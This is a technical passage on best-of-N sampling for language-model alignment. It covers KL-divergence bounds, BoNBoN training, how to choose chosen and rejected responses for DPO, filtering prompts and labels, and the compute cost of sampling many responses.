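If scores are normally distributed, a policy with the same KL divergence from the base policy as best-of-5 can gain at most 1.27 standard deviations, and best-of-5 gains 1.16. At the KL divergence of best-of-200, the limit is 2.93 and best-of-200 gains 2.75. Best-of-N therefore achieves more than 90% of the largest gain possible at its KL divergence. Mroueh stresses that no algorithm can exceed this limit. The limit would be higher for a base policy with a heavier upper tail, meaning one that occasionally writes responses with exceptionally high scores.

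### When there are few distinct responses

Many papers have quoted log N − (N − 1)/N as the exact KL of best-of-N. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound, because a real model has a finite number of possible responses and may write some of them often. Let F(y) be the probability that a base response scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses share a score, the exact distribution is

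π_N(y | x) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

The first term is the probability that no sample scores above y, and the second is the probability that all samples score below it. Subtracting the second from the first gives the probability that y is the best sample.

Their main example has only two possible responses, each with a probability of 50%, one scoring 0 and the other 1. Best-of-N returns the worse response only if all N samples are that response, which happens with probability 1 in 2^N. With N = 4, it returns the better response 94% of the time. The true KL is then 0.46 nats, while the standard formula gives 0.64. As N grows, the true KL approaches log 2, about 0.69, but the standard formula keeps growing, to 3.17 at N = 64 and 5.91 at N = 1,000.

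The win rate against the base policy also levels off, at 75% rather than 100%. Even when best-of-N always returns the better response, the base policy produces the same response half the time, and a tie counts as half a win.

The same thing happens whenever the top-scoring response is fairly common. Once best-of-N returns it almost every time, drawing more samples barely changes the output distribution. If the base policy produces that response with probability ε, the true KL levels off at log(1/ε). The KL does not always rise steadily to that limit. In another example from the paper, there are five possible responses, and the best has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The KL flattens early and rises again only when N nears 10,000 and the rare response starts to appear.

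The standard formula is usually accurate for long, open-ended responses. Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. With δ at one in a million and N = 64, the error is below 0.01 nats. They also tested Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, on a few hand-picked prompts. For prompts with few plausible responses, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was much too high even at about 20 samples. These tests scored responses by the model's own log probability or, in a second version, by brevity, and did not use a learned reward model.

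They also propose estimating the KL from the selected response's probability under the base policy, which the developer can easily compute. If that probability is ε, a simple version of the estimate is

log [ ( 1 − (1 − ε)^N ) / ε ]

This is close to log N for a very rare response and close to log(1/ε) for a common one. The simple version is almost one nat too high for rare responses, and a refined version corrects this.

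Ties between different responses have a similar effect. Under an automatic answer check, all correct solutions tie, so best-of-N cannot choose among them. If the policy solves a problem half the time, the numbers are the same as in the two-response example. Mroueh proved that log N − (N − 1)/N remains an upper bound when responses share scores. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that code is often scored by the share of test cases a program passes. These scores often tie, so their quantiles are not evenly spread between 0 and 1, and formulas based on them are approximations.

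Researchers compare alignment methods by plotting quality against KL divergence from the base policy. Plots that use the standard formula overstate this divergence for best-of-N, so its real trade-off is at least as good as they show.

### The trade-off between win rate and KL

A developer who wants a high win rate with little drift could ask for the policy with the highest possible win rate at a given KL. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, worked out this policy and compared it with best-of-N. The win rate is the average quantile, so the problem is the regularised objective from reinforcement learning with u in place of the reward. Its solution has the familiar exponential form:

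π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( c · u(y) ) / Z

The constant c sets the optimal policy's distance from the base policy. The optimal policy multiplies base probabilities by an exponential function of the quantile, and best-of-N multiplies them by a power of it. At equal KL, the two policies have almost the same win rate. Best-of-2 has a KL of 0.19 nats and a win rate of 66.7%, and the optimal policy at that KL wins 67.6% of the time. This difference is the largest for any N, and at N = 8 it is below 0.1 percentage points.

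The best-of-N distribution is also close to the optimal policy. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that any policy with nearly the best average reward for its KL must be close to the optimal policy. With the quantile as the reward, their result puts best-of-2 about 0.02 nats from the optimal policy.

Because N · u^(N−1) equals N · exp( (N − 1) · log u ), best-of-N is exactly the policy that maximises the standard reinforcement learning objective when the reward is log u and the penalty coefficient β is 1/(N − 1). A larger N therefore corresponds to a weaker penalty. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) examines when the best-of-N and reinforcement learning policies coincide.

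Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the raw score instead, and the difference matters most at the top of the ranking. If two responses are both in the top 1% and one scores three points higher, reweighting by the raw score with β = 0.5 favours the higher one by a factor of about 400, while best-of-64 favours it by a factor of 1.9 at most. A response with an extremely high score, deserved or not, therefore gains far less from best-of-N than from reinforcement learning.

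Whether this is an advantage depends on what the scores mean. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that win rate is the wrong target when scores have an absolute scale, because it counts a narrow win as much as a large one. They consider it a natural target when scores come only from comparisons, which give an order but not a meaningful scale.

Under strong assumptions, even the raw-score policy ends up close to best-of-N. Yang and colleagues analysed a model that draws every token independently from the same distribution, with a score that sums a fixed value for each token. As responses get longer, best-of-N and the optimal policy at a KL of log N reach nearly the same average score per token. In real language models, each token depends on earlier ones, and reward models do not just add up token values. The result therefore explains why best-of-N might compete with reinforcement learning, but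 does not guarantee that it will.

Best-of-N offers a good trade-off between win rate and KL, but another method can achieve a higher win rate with the same average number of samples. Beirami and colleagues compare it with a method that keeps sampling until a response reaches a fixed score. If a quarter of base responses reach that score, this method takes four samples on average and has a win rate of 87.5%, compared with 80% for best-of-4. However, its KL is 1.39 nats, more than twice that of best-of-4. Best-of-10 has almost the same KL and a win rate of 91%, but needs two and a half times as many samples.

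### Training a policy to imitate best-of-N

The simplest way to train a model to imitate best-of-N with a single sample per answer is to fine-tune it on the selected responses, the rejection sampling method described earlier. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this converges exactly to π_N, because the training loss is lowest when the policy matches the distribution of its data. In practice, Gui and colleagues found it inefficient, with only a marginal improvement over the base policy.

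Pairing the best sample with the worst uses more of the information, but training then needs a target for how far apart to push them. DPO provides no such target here because, with a deterministic score, the chosen response always outranks the rejected one, and widening the gap between them always lowers the loss. The gap is the difference between the two logarithms in the DPO loss, without the factor β. Gui and colleagues instead start from IPO, a variant of DPO that penalises the squared difference between the gap and a fixed target.

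They set the target to the average gap that π_N itself would show. Under π_N, the gap for one pair is (N − 1) · (log u⁺ − log u⁻), where u⁺ and u⁻ are the quantiles of the best and worst samples. The average of log u⁺ is −1/N, and the average of log u⁻ is −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N). Subtracting gives

target = (N − 1) · ( 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1) )

For N = 8 the target is 18.2, so the developer has no β to tune.

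However, the target gap is right only on average. With N = 8, a pair with quantiles of 0.95 and 0.20 has a gap of 10.9 under π_N, and a pair with quantiles of 0.95 and 0.02 has a gap of 27. The squared loss pushes both gaps towards 18.2, so minimising it alone does not give exactly π_N. For N = 2, which is simple enough to solve, a policy proportional to π₀ · exp(2u) minimises the loss. This is one of the optimal policies described above, and it has a win rate of 65.7% and a KL of 0.15 nats from the base policy, compared with 66.7% and 0.19 nats for best-of-2.

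A bigger practical problem is that the loss constrains only the gap, so both responses can become less likely, as with DPO. The lost probability has to go elsewhere. Gui and colleagues found that it tended to go to very long responses. Their method, BoNBoN, therefore adds the two losses together:

BoNBoN loss = α · (fine-tuning loss on the best samples) + (1 − α) · (squared loss on the pairs)

The fine-tuning term keeps the probability of the best samples high, much like the extra term that Pang and colleagues added to DPO. The weight α was set to 0.005 so that the two terms contributed about equally. Neither term penalises distance from the base policy, because π_N already stays close to it.

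Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN with Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, on two tasks: answering single requests from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and summarising Reddit posts. They first fine-tuned the model on the responses people preferred in each dataset, then sampled eight new responses per prompt and trained on the best and worst, as scored by a reward model. For comparison, they trained other copies with DPO and IPO at several values of β. Some used the same pairs as BoNBoN, and others used the datasets' original pairs, relabelled by the same reward model.

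On both tasks, BoNBoN achieved higher win rates for a given amount of drift than any of the alternatives. DPO and IPO could match its win rate only by changing the responses much more, in some cases nearly doubling their average length. On the dialogue task, BoNBoN won about 85% of comparisons with the base model, sampling one response per prompt, while the formula gives 88.9% for best-of-8 itself. Making β five times larger or smaller than the calculated value led to either a clearly lower win rate or much longer responses.

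The experiments also cast doubt on KL as a measure of drift. Response length varied widely between models in ways that the estimated KL did not reflect, though a reader would notice the difference at once. Two policies with the same KL can therefore behave quite differently, and best-of-N may still change other qualities of the responses even when its win rate is high for its KL.

These win rates also do not measure human preference. Gui and colleagues used one publicly available reward model to rank the eight samples, relabel the comparison data and determine the win rates, and they treated its scores as the ground truth. A policy that learned to exploit that reward model's errors would therefore have scored well in every comparison.

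## Which samples to pair when many are available

Max-min pairing, which pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest, stops producing better training data early as the number of samples grows. More samples should help because they widen the gap between the two scores, known as the pair's reward margin, and a wider margin makes it more likely that the chosen response really is the better one. The evidence comes from experiments on training, not on answering users.

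### Max-min pairing with up to 400 samples

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested max-min pairing on four models with seven or eight billion parameters. Two were public chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and two were Llama and Mistral base models that the team first fine-tuned on example conversations. Each model generated 5 to 200 responses per prompt, using prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of varied requests. The team scored the responses with the reward model ArmoRM, then trained each model on its own max-min pairs with one pass of DPO.

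The main test was AlpacaEval 2, the 805-question benchmark of judged comparisons that Lanchantin and colleagues also used. Judge models tend to favour longer answers, so a model can raise its plain win rate just by writing more. The length-controlled win rate corrects for this with a statistical model that predicts the judge's choices from several factors, including the difference in length, and estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. Other superficial features, such as formatting, can still sway the judge. AlpacaEval 2 results below are length-controlled unless stated otherwise.

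The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including a later run with 400 samples.

| Samples per prompt | Win rate after training on max-min pairs |
|---|---|
| No training | 23.8% |
| 2 | 31.9% |
| 5 | 45.2% |
| 20 | 46.9% |
| 60 | 43.0% |
| 200 | 43.1% |
| 400 | 42.0% |

Going from two samples to five raised the win rate by 13 points. The next 15 samples added less than two points, and results got worse beyond 20 samples. The fine-tuned Llama base model fluctuated without a clear trend, its Mistral counterpart tended to decline, and Mistral-7B-Instruct improved slightly before declining. With 805 questions, the standard error of a win rate near 50% can be as large as 1.8 points, so the small rise between 5 and 20 samples may be noise. The later fall is less likely to be noise because several models showed it.

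### Twenty-one pairings of the same samples

To find a better rule, Xiao and colleagues drew 200 samples per prompt and selected those with the highest and lowest scores, plus the five whose scores were closest to the mean (μ) and to one and two standard deviations (σ) above and below it. These seven responses can form 21 pairs, so the team built 21 datasets for each of the four models and trained 84 policies.

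For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing the response at μ + 2σ with the one at μ − 2σ gave a win rate of 48.18%, three points higher than max-min pairing with five samples and five points higher than max-min pairing with the same 200 samples. The μ + 2σ and μ − 2σ pairing was also the best in most other cases. When both responses scored high, at μ + 2σ and μ + σ, the win rate was only 34.63%. No pairing left any model below its starting point.

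Most of the improvement came from changing the rejected response. With the highest-scoring response as the chosen one, moving the rejected response from the lowest score to μ − 2σ raised the win rate from 43.1% to 48.1%. If scores follow a normal distribution, about five of 200 samples fall below μ − 2σ, so the change means rejecting roughly the fifth-worst response instead of the worst.

A smaller set of pairings with 400 samples showed the same pattern. Each row of the table is a choice of rejected response, and the columns give the win rates with two different chosen responses.

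| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% | – |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that μ − 2σ is the key position for the rejected response. The table supports a looser rule of avoiding the lowest scorer and keeping a clear margin. When the highest scorer was the chosen response, rejecting an average response gave results within a point of those from rejecting one at μ − 2σ.

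The team also tried positions at three and four standard deviations. Choosing the rejected response there worked about as badly as choosing the lowest scorer. This result was almost inevitable, because the lowest of 200 normally distributed scores is on average 2.75σ below the mean, so the response closest to μ − 4σ is nearly always the lowest scorer.

### What the extra samples bought

Xiao and colleagues finally recommend a simpler rule, in which the chosen response is the highest-scoring of all N samples and the rejected response is the lowest-scoring of five random samples. A larger N then improves the chosen response without making the rejected one more extreme.

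For normally distributed scores, the worst of five responses is a poor stand-in for the response at μ − 2σ, although it has been described as an effective one. It lies 1.16σ below the mean on average and falls below μ − 2σ only 11% of the time. Using the worst of five may still work because the exact position matters little. In the 400-sample experiment, μ − σ did nearly as well as μ − 2σ.

With this rule, all four models improved as N rose from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also improved and then levelled off with a different reward model, Skywork. More samples can therefore help if the rejected response does not have an extreme reward score.

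The gain was small for the amount of sampling. In their main comparison, Xiao and colleagues report 49.1% for their method and 42.0% for max-min pairing, both with 400 samples. The 49.1% matches the result for pairing the highest scorer with μ − 2σ, so it probably comes from that pairing and not from the worst-of-five rule. The comparison also favours the new method, because max-min pairing does better with fewer samples. In the team's own run, it reached 45.2% with five. *SimPO* reports 48.2% for DPO with the same model, also with five samples per prompt.

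Using eighty times as many samples therefore raised the score by 3.9 points over one baseline and 0.9 over the other. The two baselines follow nearly the same recipe but differ by three points, so differences of that size between pairing rules deserve caution. The new method led the published baseline by somewhat more on two other measures, with a plain win rate of 50.2% against 47.5% and a score of 37.3% against 35.2% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult requests. Changing the loss made a larger difference on the length-controlled measure, where *SimPO* reports 53.7% for its own loss with five samples.

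A developer who wants responses near μ + 2σ and μ − 2σ may not need hundreds of samples. If scores are normally distributed, the best and worst of about 27 samples lie, on average, two standard deviations from the mean. Their distance from the mean would vary from prompt to prompt, and picking the responses closest to the two targets from 200 samples largely avoids that variation.

### Overfitting or uninformative pairs

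Xiao and colleagues suspect that pairing the highest and lowest scorers from many samples causes overfitting, where the policy learns quirks of the training pairs that do not carry over to new prompts. Across six datasets that all used the highest scorer as the chosen response, training loss was lowest when the rejected response was the lowest scorer. Training loss also fell as N rose from 5 to 400, but the win rate did not improve to match.

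A low training loss is weak evidence of overfitting. The loss falls quickly on pairs that the policy can easily tell apart, such as those with a very bad rejected response. Overfitting would appear as a gap between the loss on training pairs and the loss on unseen pairs built by the same rule, but the reported curves cover only training pairs. Each policy also trained on each of its pairs only once, so it had little chance to memorise them.

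Their mathematical argument also has a gap. They treat the DPO loss as −log σ of the difference between the two reward-model scores, and reason that as N grows, this difference grows, σ flattens out and the learning signal fades. However, the DPO loss contains the policy's log-probability ratios, not the reward model's scores. At the first step it equals log 2 for every pair, however wide the margin. ArmoRM's margins also appear too small to produce this effect. In *Humanline*, a threshold of only 0.01 removed 18% of the pairs, and even at a difference of 0.05, σ is still very close to one half.

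A simpler possibility is that the lowest-scoring of several hundred responses is often broken, for example cut off early or repetitive. The policy rarely produces such responses, so learning to avoid them would barely improve its normal answers. Reading a sample of the lowest-scoring responses would be an easy way to check.

### Rejected responses from smaller models

Some support for this possibility comes from a different setting, in which a strong model supplies the chosen responses. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code, first on GPT-4o's solutions and then with DPO on about 24,000 further problems. For each of these further problems, the chosen response was a GPT-4o solution that passed the problem's tests, and the rejected response was a solution that failed at least one. Only the source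 of the rejected response varied.

Rejected solutions usually come from the model being trained, on the theory that it learns most from its own mistakes. Cai and colleagues found that smaller models were a better source in all 18 combinations they tried. When they gradually replaced a 14-billion-parameter model's own failed solutions with those of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the larger model's accuracy rose from 59.7% to 63.3%. They estimate that the smaller models also used 2 to 108 times less computation to generate the solutions.

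Two further experiments help to explain the result. In the first, the team replaced the rejected solutions with meaningless text of the same length. For the three largest models, this was little better than continuing to train on the chosen solutions. In the second, the team sampled eight failed solutions per problem from the same source and picked one that the trained model was either likely or unlikely to write, matching the alternatives for length and share of tests passed. With a 1.5-billion-parameter source, the unlikely solutions led to an accuracy of 63.1% and the likely ones to 61.9%.

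A useful rejected response therefore seems to be a real attempt at the task that the policy would rarely produce. The lowest-scoring response among hundreds of samples is probably rare enough, but it may not be a real attempt. This link is a guess, because Cai and colleagues did not vary N and their chosen responses did not come from the policy.

### Does the margin or the chosen response matter more?

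In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) took both responses in each pair from weak models. They hypothesise that the difference in quality between the two responses (the delta) can improve a model even if the chosen response is no better than what the model already writes.

The first demonstration of this used a simple feature of style, the number of bold headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used 5.9 on average. Fine-tuning it on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, with almost every word becoming a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged. The model had learned the direction of the difference within each pair, and DPO moved it far beyond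 the number of headings in any training response.

The larger experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had been fine-tuned but not preference-trained. Its developers had built their preference data from the responses of several strong models, with GPT-4o as the judge. Geng and colleagues replaced these pairs with new ones, in which the chosen response came from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected response from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, with no judge scoring them. Training on the new pairs raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. The 3-billion-parameter model itself averages only 57.5.

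Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models of different sizes, always using the larger model's response as the chosen one. Results improved as the average quality gap grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Once the chosen responses were as good as those of the model being trained, their quality mattered little. But preferring the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made Tülu worse, despite the positive quality gap. Both responses in these pairs were much better than Tülu's own, and DPO made both less likely.

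Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) started from the same Tülu model in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They collected five responses from various models for each UltraFeedback prompt and ranked the responses with a reward model. The table shows the AlpacaEval 2 win rate when one side of the pair stays fixed and the other changes.

| Rank of the response that changes | Chosen is always the best | Rejected is always the worst |
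|---|---|---|
| Best | – | 36.5% |
| Second | 33.6% | 30.9% |
| Third | 34.2% | 26.7% |
| Fourth | 34.5% | 25.8% |
| Worst | 36.5% | – |

Changing the rejected response moved the result by three points, and changing the chosen one moved it by eleven. Changing the chosen response also widened the margin between the two, so Pan and colleagues ran another experiment to separate the effect of the chosen response's quality from that of the margin. Better chosen responses at a nearly constant margin added 7.1 to 8.7 points, whereas a wider margin with identical chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4.

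Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Pan and colleagues rely mainly on AlpacaEval 2, while Geng and colleagues average 11 benchmarks that include maths, knowledge and coding. On AlpacaEval 2 alone, weak chosen responses did hold Tülu back in Geng and colleagues' data, where it reached 36.1% with chosen responses from the 3-billion-parameter model but only 15.8% with those from the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Some of Pan and colleagues' low-quality chosen responses may also have been worse than Tülu's own, and Geng and colleagues expect quality to matter in that case. This can't be checked from the two teams' results because they measured quality on different scales.

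Both sets of results suggest that widening an already clear margin achieves little. Best-of-N pairs reach a clear margin with few samples. The reward model scores the chosen response above the policy's average, and with five samples the margin is already 2.3 standard deviations. In Pan and colleagues' data, using the worst of five as the rejected response even worked best, which fits the finding that only more extreme selection does harm.

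Pan and colleagues also derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss. If the chosen responses come from a distribution π_w and the rejected ones come independently from π_l, that policy is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · [ π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x) ]^(1/β) / Z(x)

The formula helps to explain why a larger N adds so little. Suppose that the chosen response is the best of N and the rejected one is a fresh random sample from the base policy. The ratio in brackets is then proportional to u^(N−1), where u is the reward quantile, and the loss is lowest for the best-of-M distribution with

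M = 1 + (N − 1)/β

Xiao and colleagues used β = 0.01 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. At that value, pairs built from five samples already have best-of-401 as their target. One pass of training stops far short of that target, so moving it further away may make little difference.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on reasoning in *Decomposing the Delta*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on maths solutions. The rejected solutions always came from the same weak model, and the chosen ones from a series of stronger models. As the gap between the two sources grew, results on science and coding questions improved, while results on maths barely changed. The chosen solutions also got better, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of the gap from the effect of their quality.

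Lee and colleagues then had a judge rate each solution, for example on whether every step followed from the one before. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest rating gaps matched or beat training on all 16,500. Keeping only pairs with wide gaps can therefore save training time, even if widening the gap in every pair does not help.

They also built four datasets from the same 3,500 problems, covering every combination of correct and incorrect answers. The model's maths average was about 71.1% before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% after it, even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one right. A one-point gain may therefore have little to do with which response is labelled "chosen". The labels do have some effect, though. When Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer its own responses to those of a smaller model, its average rose from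 63.9 to 64.3, while training with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2.

### Selecting pairs by what the policy has yet to learn

The reward model's margin measures the gap between two responses' scores, but not whether the policy already ranks them correctly. The implicit reward described earlier can help check this. The implicit margin is the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards, and it is large when the policy has already moved towards the chosen response.

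*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found only a weak correlation between the reward model's margin and the policy's implicit margin. Some pairs with a large positive implicit margin had a strongly negative margin under the reward model. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes selecting pairs by the difference between the two, so a pair ranks high if its margin is wide under the reward model but not yet under the policy. The paper reports better results than with either margin alone, across several models and losses.

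A calculation by Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, leads to a similar rule. They ask how much one DPO update on a given pair would raise the average quality of the policy's responses. To a first approximation, this is the overlap between two directions in the space of the model's parameters: the direction that raises average quality fastest and the direction of the DPO update. Computing it exactly for every pair would be too expensive. They therefore assume that the gradients for two different responses are nearly unrelated and about equally large, which leaves

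gain ≈ constant · σ(−z) · ( q(y⁺) − q(y⁻) )

Here q measures quality and z is the implicit margin. At the start of training z is zero for every pair, so the best pair is the one with the largest difference in quality. Max-min pairing selects this pair if the scores are right. Later in training, the factor σ(−z) reduces the weight of pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. At z = 3, the factor is about a tenth of its initial value.

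Jin and colleagues tested the rule on four tasks that involve imitating a user's writing, with ten candidates per prompt from LLaMA2-7B. They measured quality by word overlap with what the user had written. Pairs with the largest difference in quality beat pairs selected by implicit reward on all four tasks. Adding the factor σ(−z) raised the overlap score from 0.251 to 0.264 for news headlines and by less than 0.003 on the other tasks. Plain max-min pairing thus worked well with ten samples, but the pairs were chosen with the same measure used in the test, and a learned reward model is not guaranteed to match that measure.

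Another approach, active preference learning, spends a limited labelling budget on the pairs that seem most informative. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested one such method in online DPO on four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The method favours prompts on which the policy is uncertain, then takes the pairs with the largest implicit margins. They compared it with drawing pairs at random, using the same number of labels. A judge or reward model labelled the preferences in both cases.

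Active selection brought no consistent gain in win rate, and each cycle of labelling and updating took about 20 times as long as with random selection. It did prevent some failures. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with one of the reward models, random selection lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points because some runs collapsed, while active selection left accuracy unchanged. The differences were much smaller for stronger base models. Other active methods might do better, but labels are easy to obtain when a reward model scores every sample, which removes most of the reason to limit how many are used.

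### Filtering prompts and checking labels

Discarding whole prompts can matter as much as choosing between responses. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which has the same first author as the 21-pairing study, ranked UltraFeedback prompts by the average score of ten sampled responses and treated a low average as a sign of difficulty. It then trained models on max-min pairs from five samples per prompt.

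Pairs from the hardest quarter of the prompts raised Tülu's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 18.1% to 24.2%, while pairs from the same number of easier prompts raised it to 29.5%, averaged over three random selections. Mistral-7B-Instruct also did better with easier prompts, reaching 28.6% rather than 26.0%. Prompt difficulty made almost no difference for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a stronger model. Taking the chosen response from 20 samples instead of five did not solve the problem of hard prompts, but training on only the easiest 30% of prompts improved the overall result.

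The three selections of easier prompts gave Tülu win rates between 28.2% and 30.8%. The random choice of prompts alone can therefore shift the result by almost three points, as much as the best of the 21 pairings gained over five-sample max-min.

Average scores are an imperfect measure of difficulty, because the absolute level of a reward model's scores can differ from prompt to prompt. On a sample of prompts, GPT-4o's difficulty ratings fell into the same quarter as the average scores more than 85% of the time, which suggests that the measure works reasonably well here.

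A filter can also target the labels. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, used a reward model to check five public preference datasets. In four of them, it agreed with only 70% to 80% of the labels. The team built UltraMix from pairs with well-written prompts on which the label and the reward model agreed. It was 30% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets, but raised a Llama model's average over 14 benchmarks to 56.0, compared with 54.0 for TuluDPO. A first version, filtered only by prompt quality, difficulty and reward, reached 54.2. Most of the gain came from then adding 20,000 pairs on maths, coding and general requests to restore the balance of tasks.

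For max-min pairs, this check needs a second reward model, because the first one produced the labels. Deng and colleagues found that even the pairs with the widest margins under one strong reward model could be ambiguous under another with a similar score on a standard benchmark.

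## What sampling N responses costs

The compute needed for sampling and scoring grows in proportion to N, while training on one pair per prompt takes the same amount for any N. With more than a handful of samples per prompt, a developer therefore uses most of the compute on responses that never enter the training set.

### Counting operations

A model with P parameters performs about 2P arithmetic operations to generate one token, because each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition. A reward model of the same size also performs about 2P operations for each token it reads. Training takes about 6P operations per token: 2P to compute the output and 4P to compute the gradients. DPO adds another 2P to run the reference model, whose probabilities appear in the loss. These counts leave out the prompt and the attention operations that increase with the length of the text.

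Suppose that the policy and the reward model both have P parameters and that every response has L tokens. For each prompt,

sampling and scoring = N · L · (2P + 2P) = 4NLP

training on one pair = 2 · L · (6P + 2P) = 16LP

Sampling and scoring the responses takes as much compute as training when N = 4. With 60,000 prompts, 500-token responses and 8 billion parameters in each model, training takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations at any N. The table shows how the compute for sampling and scoring grows with N. The last column gives the expected best score in standard deviations above the mean, assuming normally distributed scores.

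| N | Operations for sampling and scoring | Share of the total | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ | 33% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 56% | 1.16 |
| 16 | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 80% | 1.77 |
| 64 | 6.1 × 10¹⁹ | 94% | 2.34 |
| 200 | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 98% | 2.75 |

Raising N from 5 to 200 multiplies the compute for sampling and scoring by 40 and total compute by about 23, while the expected best score rises only from 1.16 to 2.75 standard deviations above the mean. Each extra sample adds an average of 0.29 standard deviations between N = 1 and N = 5, but only 0.008 between N = 5 and N = 200. Xiao and colleagues gained at most 3.9 points from eighty times as many samples, which fits this pattern.

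The choice of scorer also affects how much compute is needed. A program that checks final answers uses almost none, which halves the compute per sample. A judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a rating can use more compute than the sampling, because it has to generate text too.

### Why time and money do not follow the count

Generation usually takes more time per operation than scoring or training, because the GPU has to read all the parameters from memory for each new token. Nvidia's H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second and read roughly 3 terabytes per second. At two bytes per parameter, it takes about 5 milliseconds to read an 8-billion-parameter model. The GPU could do the arithmetic for more than 300 tokens in that time, but it produces only one when generating a single response.

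When a GPU generates many responses in parallel, it can read the model's weights once per step for all of them. Its memory limits how many it can generate at once, because it also has to store intermediate results for every earlier token of every response. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) reports fitting 120 responses at once on an H100, and notes that N barely affects how long a user waits as long as all the responses fit. Beyond that point, the developer needs more GPUs or has to run several batches in turn.

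This helps a developer who is answering one user more than one who is building a dataset. With 60,000 prompts, responses to different prompts can fill the GPU even at N = 5, so N = 200 still takes about 40 times as much GPU time.

The choice of software can affect sampling time as much as N does. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared two libraries on the same generation task with a 7-billion-parameter model. vLLM, which is built for generation, was 12 times faster than Hugging Face's transformers, a popular library for training.

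The GPU processes the prompt once and reuses the stored results for all N responses. With a 2,000-token document and 500-token summaries, sampling five summaries means processing 4,500 tokens instead of 12,500. A separate reward model cannot reuse the policy's stored results, so it has to process the text from the beginning (Manvi, Singh and Ermon, 2024, *Adaptive Inference-Time Compute*).

Unusually long responses, however, make large groups slower. If one response in 100 is far longer than usual, the chance that a prompt's group contains one is 5% at N = 5 and 87% at N = 200. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing*, a survey of 16 reinforcement learning libraries, describes how the slowest response holds up an entire batch while the GPUs reserved for training stand idle. Lambert calls this a common problem when training reasoning models. The delay matters little to a developer who samples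 a whole dataset in one go, because new prompts can replace finished responses until the very end, but in online training it recurs at every update.

### Cutting weak samples short

Finishing a response that is going badly after 100 tokens may waste compute. Speculative rejection, the method of Sun and colleagues, starts far more responses than the GPU could hold at full length, for example 5,000. When memory is nearly full, the reward model scores the unfinished responses and the program drops a fixed fraction of them, such as the lowest-scoring half. The rest continue until memory fills up again. The user receives the highest-scoring finished response.

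The method relies on early scores predicting final ones. Sun and colleagues sampled 1,000 responses to one prompt and scored each after 256 tokens. Stopping every response that scored below the eventual winner at that point would have saved about 85% of the tokens and still found the winner. Nobody knows the winner's early score in advance, so the method stops a fixed share of responses instead.

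With one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, speculative rejection on a single GPU matched the reward that ordinary best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs to reach. It saved less compute with the chat version, whose responses were shorter and left less generation to cut. Some of the advantage may come from software, because speculative rejection ran on its own optimised system while ordinary best-of-N used the standard generation function in the transformers library.

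Manvi and colleagues trained the policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, to predict at any point in its response whether it would do better by starting again. The training data were pairs of the model's own responses to real user prompts, scored by ArmoRM. On AlpacaEval, the trained model began 16 responses per prompt and dropped 12 of them after 128 tokens. This reduced the average number of tokens per prompt from 7,259 to 3,220, while the win rate against GPT-4 fell only from 33.8% to 33.2%. Sampling a single response gave a win rate of 21.2%.

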